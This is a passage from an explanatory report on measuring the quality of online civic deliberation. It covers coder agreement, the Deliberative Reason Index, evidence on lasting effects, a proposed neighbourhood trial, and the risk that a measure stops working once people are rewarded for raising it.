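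Surveys also have a weakness, because insincere people are unlikely to report their insincerity. Kies suggests asking participants whether the others seemed sincere, but this measures trust as much as sincerity. He would also adjust the standards to the setting, expecting more diversity from a neutral newspaper's forum than from a partisan newspaper's. That is reasonable, but a council that sets its own standard should publish it before seeing the results.

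### How far to trust the coders

If two coders disagree about the quality of the same comment, its score depends on who read it. Researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Shizgal and colleagues had six AI models score the 100 Israeli meetings. The models agreed poorly on the Discourse Quality Index, with an average alpha of only 0.40, and their agreement on the level of justification was hardly better than chance, at 0.08. They agreed much more on courtesy, with an alpha of 0.79 for "respect and civility" in another scoring scheme. Schemes that an AI drew up after reading ten similar meetings reached 0.57 to 0.58. The index may have done poorly partly because the researchers applied it to passages of up to 1,500 words instead of single speeches.

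Human coders in the same study agreed well on an easier task, judging whether each of 162 short exchanges was good or bad deliberation (alpha of 0.79). An AI model then matched their verdict in 82 per cent of 50 test cases. But the researchers had discarded every exchange on which the humans disagreed, so the test left out the hardest ones.

People do not always agree this well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that agreement between human coders varies widely between studies, and that alpha can be low just because a label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark ten of the same 100 comments as showing a change of mind, but only four comments are marked by both. They agree on 88 comments, yet alpha is about 0.34, because two people who each mark so few would agree on most of the 100 by chance.

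A council could reasonably let software count insults and replies. To measure justification, it should have at least two people code a random sample of comments without knowing which version of the site each came from. It should also report agreement for each category, since an average would hide agreement as low as 0.08 in one category.

### Whether a group reasoned together

People can exchange polite, well-argued comments without taking in anything the others wrote. The Deliberative Reason Index, developed by Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri, therefore ignores the comments and examines how people's reasons relate to their conclusions:

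1. Each participant privately rates 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few options.
2. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. Both figures are correlations between −1 and 1.
3. The gap between the two correlations shows how far the pair's agreement on options departs from their agreement on reasons.
4. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap.

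Take three residents discussing a night bus.

| Pair | Similarity of reasons | Similarity of preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the index is 0.4. A and C disagree about nearly everything but do not lower the score much, because their different preferences reflect different reasons. B and C lower it because they lean towards the same options but disagree about the reasons. The index therefore measures something close to meta-agreement rather than consensus.

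In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) applied this measure to 19 forums. In one, a jury of twelve citizens discussed a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. They already agreed on many of the considerations but were divided over the road. The researchers attribute this division to misleading claims by both sides in the public debate. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and rose most where participants had first worked out their own rules for the discussion or done similar group-building exercises. A control group that only answered the survey twice did not improve.

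These forums had facilitators and balanced information. The analysis included only 387 of the 722 participants. An open website would probably get a lower response, because rating thirty statements takes longer than many visits last. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explores having software write the statements, which would reduce the council's work but not the residents'.

Another limit of the index is that a group can score well when its members are like-minded or share a false belief. Flechtner (2026) therefore measures diversity separately in *The Deliberative Deficit*. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the quality of the talk matched that of human deliberation, but the index rose little, and the agents started with about a third of the diversity found in human assemblies. This matters for a council because residents can paste in AI-written comments,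 which could raise a discourse score even if nobody had thought about the issue.

Random answers can also produce a respectable score. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) reports average scores of 0.39 for 30 simulated people answering at random and 0.68 for 100. Giving less weight to correlations close to zero, as Veri proposes, lowers these scores to 0.13 and −0.09. Niemeyer and colleagues associate random answers with a score near 0. The difference may arise because Veri's simulations compared two halves of a group instead of pairs of people. A council should first run random answers through its own survey and formula, then compare residents' scores before and after the discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that scores from different surveys are not strictly comparable.

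### Testing people away from the site

None of these measures establishes that a resident has become more open-minded. She may ask her opponents good questions because the comment box prompts her to, and stop when the prompt disappears. She may also have been open-minded before she registered. The experiment proposed earlier addresses both problems. It randomly assigns people to different display orders and tests them months later on a new subject, without the order they had used, in line with DemocracyNext's removal standard. But it tests them only on the site, and a person's virtues should also show in other settings.

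For example, the council could invite people from both versions of the site to a public meeting about a school. Observers who did not know which version each person had used would record whether they asked about other people's reasons and described those reasons fairly. The most interested residents will tend to accept the invitation, so the council should check whether equal shares of both groups attend.

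Some philosophers doubt that there is a stable trait to find. Situationists such as Gilbert Harman and John Doris argue from psychological experiments that circumstances explain much of the behaviour we attribute to character. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked theology students to walk across a campus to give a talk, on a route that passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who believed they were late. Whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. A resident might likewise be open-minded on a free evening and dismissive while waiting for a bus.

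One reply is that true virtue is rare, so experiments on ordinary people cannot show that it doesn't exist. This defends the ideal but is little help to a council that hopes to spread virtue among thousands of residents. Another reply, from Rachana Kamtekar, is that a virtuous person responds to reasons and so need not act the same way in every situation. A student who hurried past may have been thinking of the people waiting for him. If that is right, observers should ask people why they acted as they did.

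The reply that appeals to averages is more useful for measurement. A person's behaviour on one occasion is a poor predictor of her behaviour on another, but her average over many occasions is steadier. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.2, averages over ten occasions correlate at about 0.7 with averages over another ten. One meeting is therefore too little to judge a person by, though comparing two large groups requires fewer occasions per person.

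Doris accepts that people can have narrow traits, which hold within one kind of situation. A resident could be reliably fair-minded on the council's site and nowhere else. That would be valuable while the site existed, but it would be due mostly to the design. Situationism therefore weakens the claim that a platform improves character, but it strengthens the case for good procedures.

### What lasts after deliberation

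The best evidence of lasting effects comes from America in One Room, a weekend deliberation held in Dallas in September 2019. Participants read balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in moderated groups of about thirteen. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared 523 registered voters who took part with a control group of 844.

By the end of the weekend, Democrats and Republicans had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. Ten months later their views had largely reverted, and the comparison with the control group showed no clear lasting effect. But compared with the control group, participants followed the election campaign more closely, were more confident that their opinions were worth listening to, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. A year after the weekend, Joe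 Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group.

The lasting changes were in political engagement, which is valuable but differs from open-mindedness, and voting for a particular candidate is not a virtue. People willing to spend a weekend debating in Dallas may differ from those who only answer surveys. Fishkin and colleagues found that the two groups began with similar views about people who strongly disagreed with them, and that dropouts did not change the balance. These checks help but cannot rule out every difference. The researchers attribute only about two percentage points of the extra support for Biden to opinions that shifted over the weekend, so most of it remains unexplained.

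The effects may reach beyond the participants. DemocracyNext, citing a 2021 review by Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet, reports that people talk more about politics with family and colleagues after taking part in an assembly. This does not necessarily mean that the conversations are better, and people who agree to join an assembly may already be inclined to discuss politics.

Both findings come from organised assemblies of recruited people, not from open websites that people visit briefly. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues examine in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* whether automated deliberation can also create more deliberative voters. Stanford's platform allows such work on a larger scale and has hosted up to 1,000 people in 104 small groups. But participants still meet at a set time and take turns to speak, so even good results would not carry over to an open list of proposals.

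### A trial of two orders

Suppose a platform runs separate consultations in 60 neighbourhoods, with about 200 participants in each, and wants to know whether a coverage order is more inclusive than a shuffled one. An approval order would be too easy an opponent. The trial could go as follows:

1. Pair neighbourhoods of similar size and housing, and toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the coverage order.
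2. Shuffle proposals everywhere until each has had fifty readers. Use the approvals from this phase to identify opinion groups, so that the order under test cannot influence who belongs to which group.
3. Switch half the neighbourhoods to coverage for the remaining weeks and keep shuffling in the others.
4. Count readers after the switch, and have coders who do not know the order judge a sample of comments.

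Randomising individual visitors would not work here, because people who saw one order would read and answer comments by people who saw the other. The neighbourhood must also be the unit of analysis, just as Li and colleagues based their main result on the 391 groups rather than on individual participants. Neighbours resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of strangers. If 5 per cent of the variation in an outcome lies between neighbourhoods, 6,000 people in 30 neighbourhoods provide only as much information as about 550 independent people. The formula used earlier then gives a detectable effect of about 0.17 standard deviations.

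| Claim | Outcome | Result that would count against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (main outcome) | Readers from outside each small group for the proposal its members approve most | Less than 20% more than under shuffling |
| Dialogue | Share of questions and objections that get an answer | No increase |
| Reflection | Share of residents who can state another group's reason in terms that group accepts | No increase |
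| Possible harm | Share of visitors who leave without opening a proposal | A clear increase |

The 20 per cent threshold is a judgement about how much extra attention would justify a more complicated sorting order that is easier to manipulate with fake accounts. The council should publish it in advance. If the whole margin of error lies below 20 per cent, the inclusion argument for coverage fails. If the margin includes values above and below 20 per cent, the trial is inconclusive and the council needs more neighbourhoods. Small groups might also gain readers without getting more answers, which would support the claim about inclusion but not the one about dialogue.

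### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. A measure of deliberation can fail in the same way if someone's pay or reputation depends on it.

Suppose the council pays its contractor a bonus for lowering the Gini coefficient. The contractor could limit everyone to one comment, which would reduce the coefficient among commenters to 0 without getting any silent residents to write. A bonus for the number of people who have approved a proposal near the top would encourage the contractor to make the "like" button bigger, since people who approve more proposals are more likely to find one of them on the first page. A bonus for discourse quality could lead the contractor to use software that adds "because" and a courteous phrase to every comment.

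In each case, the measure improves while what it is supposed to represent stays the same or gets worse. The risk is highest when an AI model does the scoring and the contractor can use it too, because the contractor can try different wordings until the score rises. Kies expects that software will measure deliberation in real time, which would make such tuning easier.

The council should therefore not tie bonuses to these measures, and should have an independent body collect them. It can also pair each measure with another that would reveal the obvious way to game it, such as the Gini coefficient with the number of people who comment. The evaluators could read a random sample of discussions in full each year and choose some of their questions only after the consultation has closed, when nobody can redesign the site to suit them.
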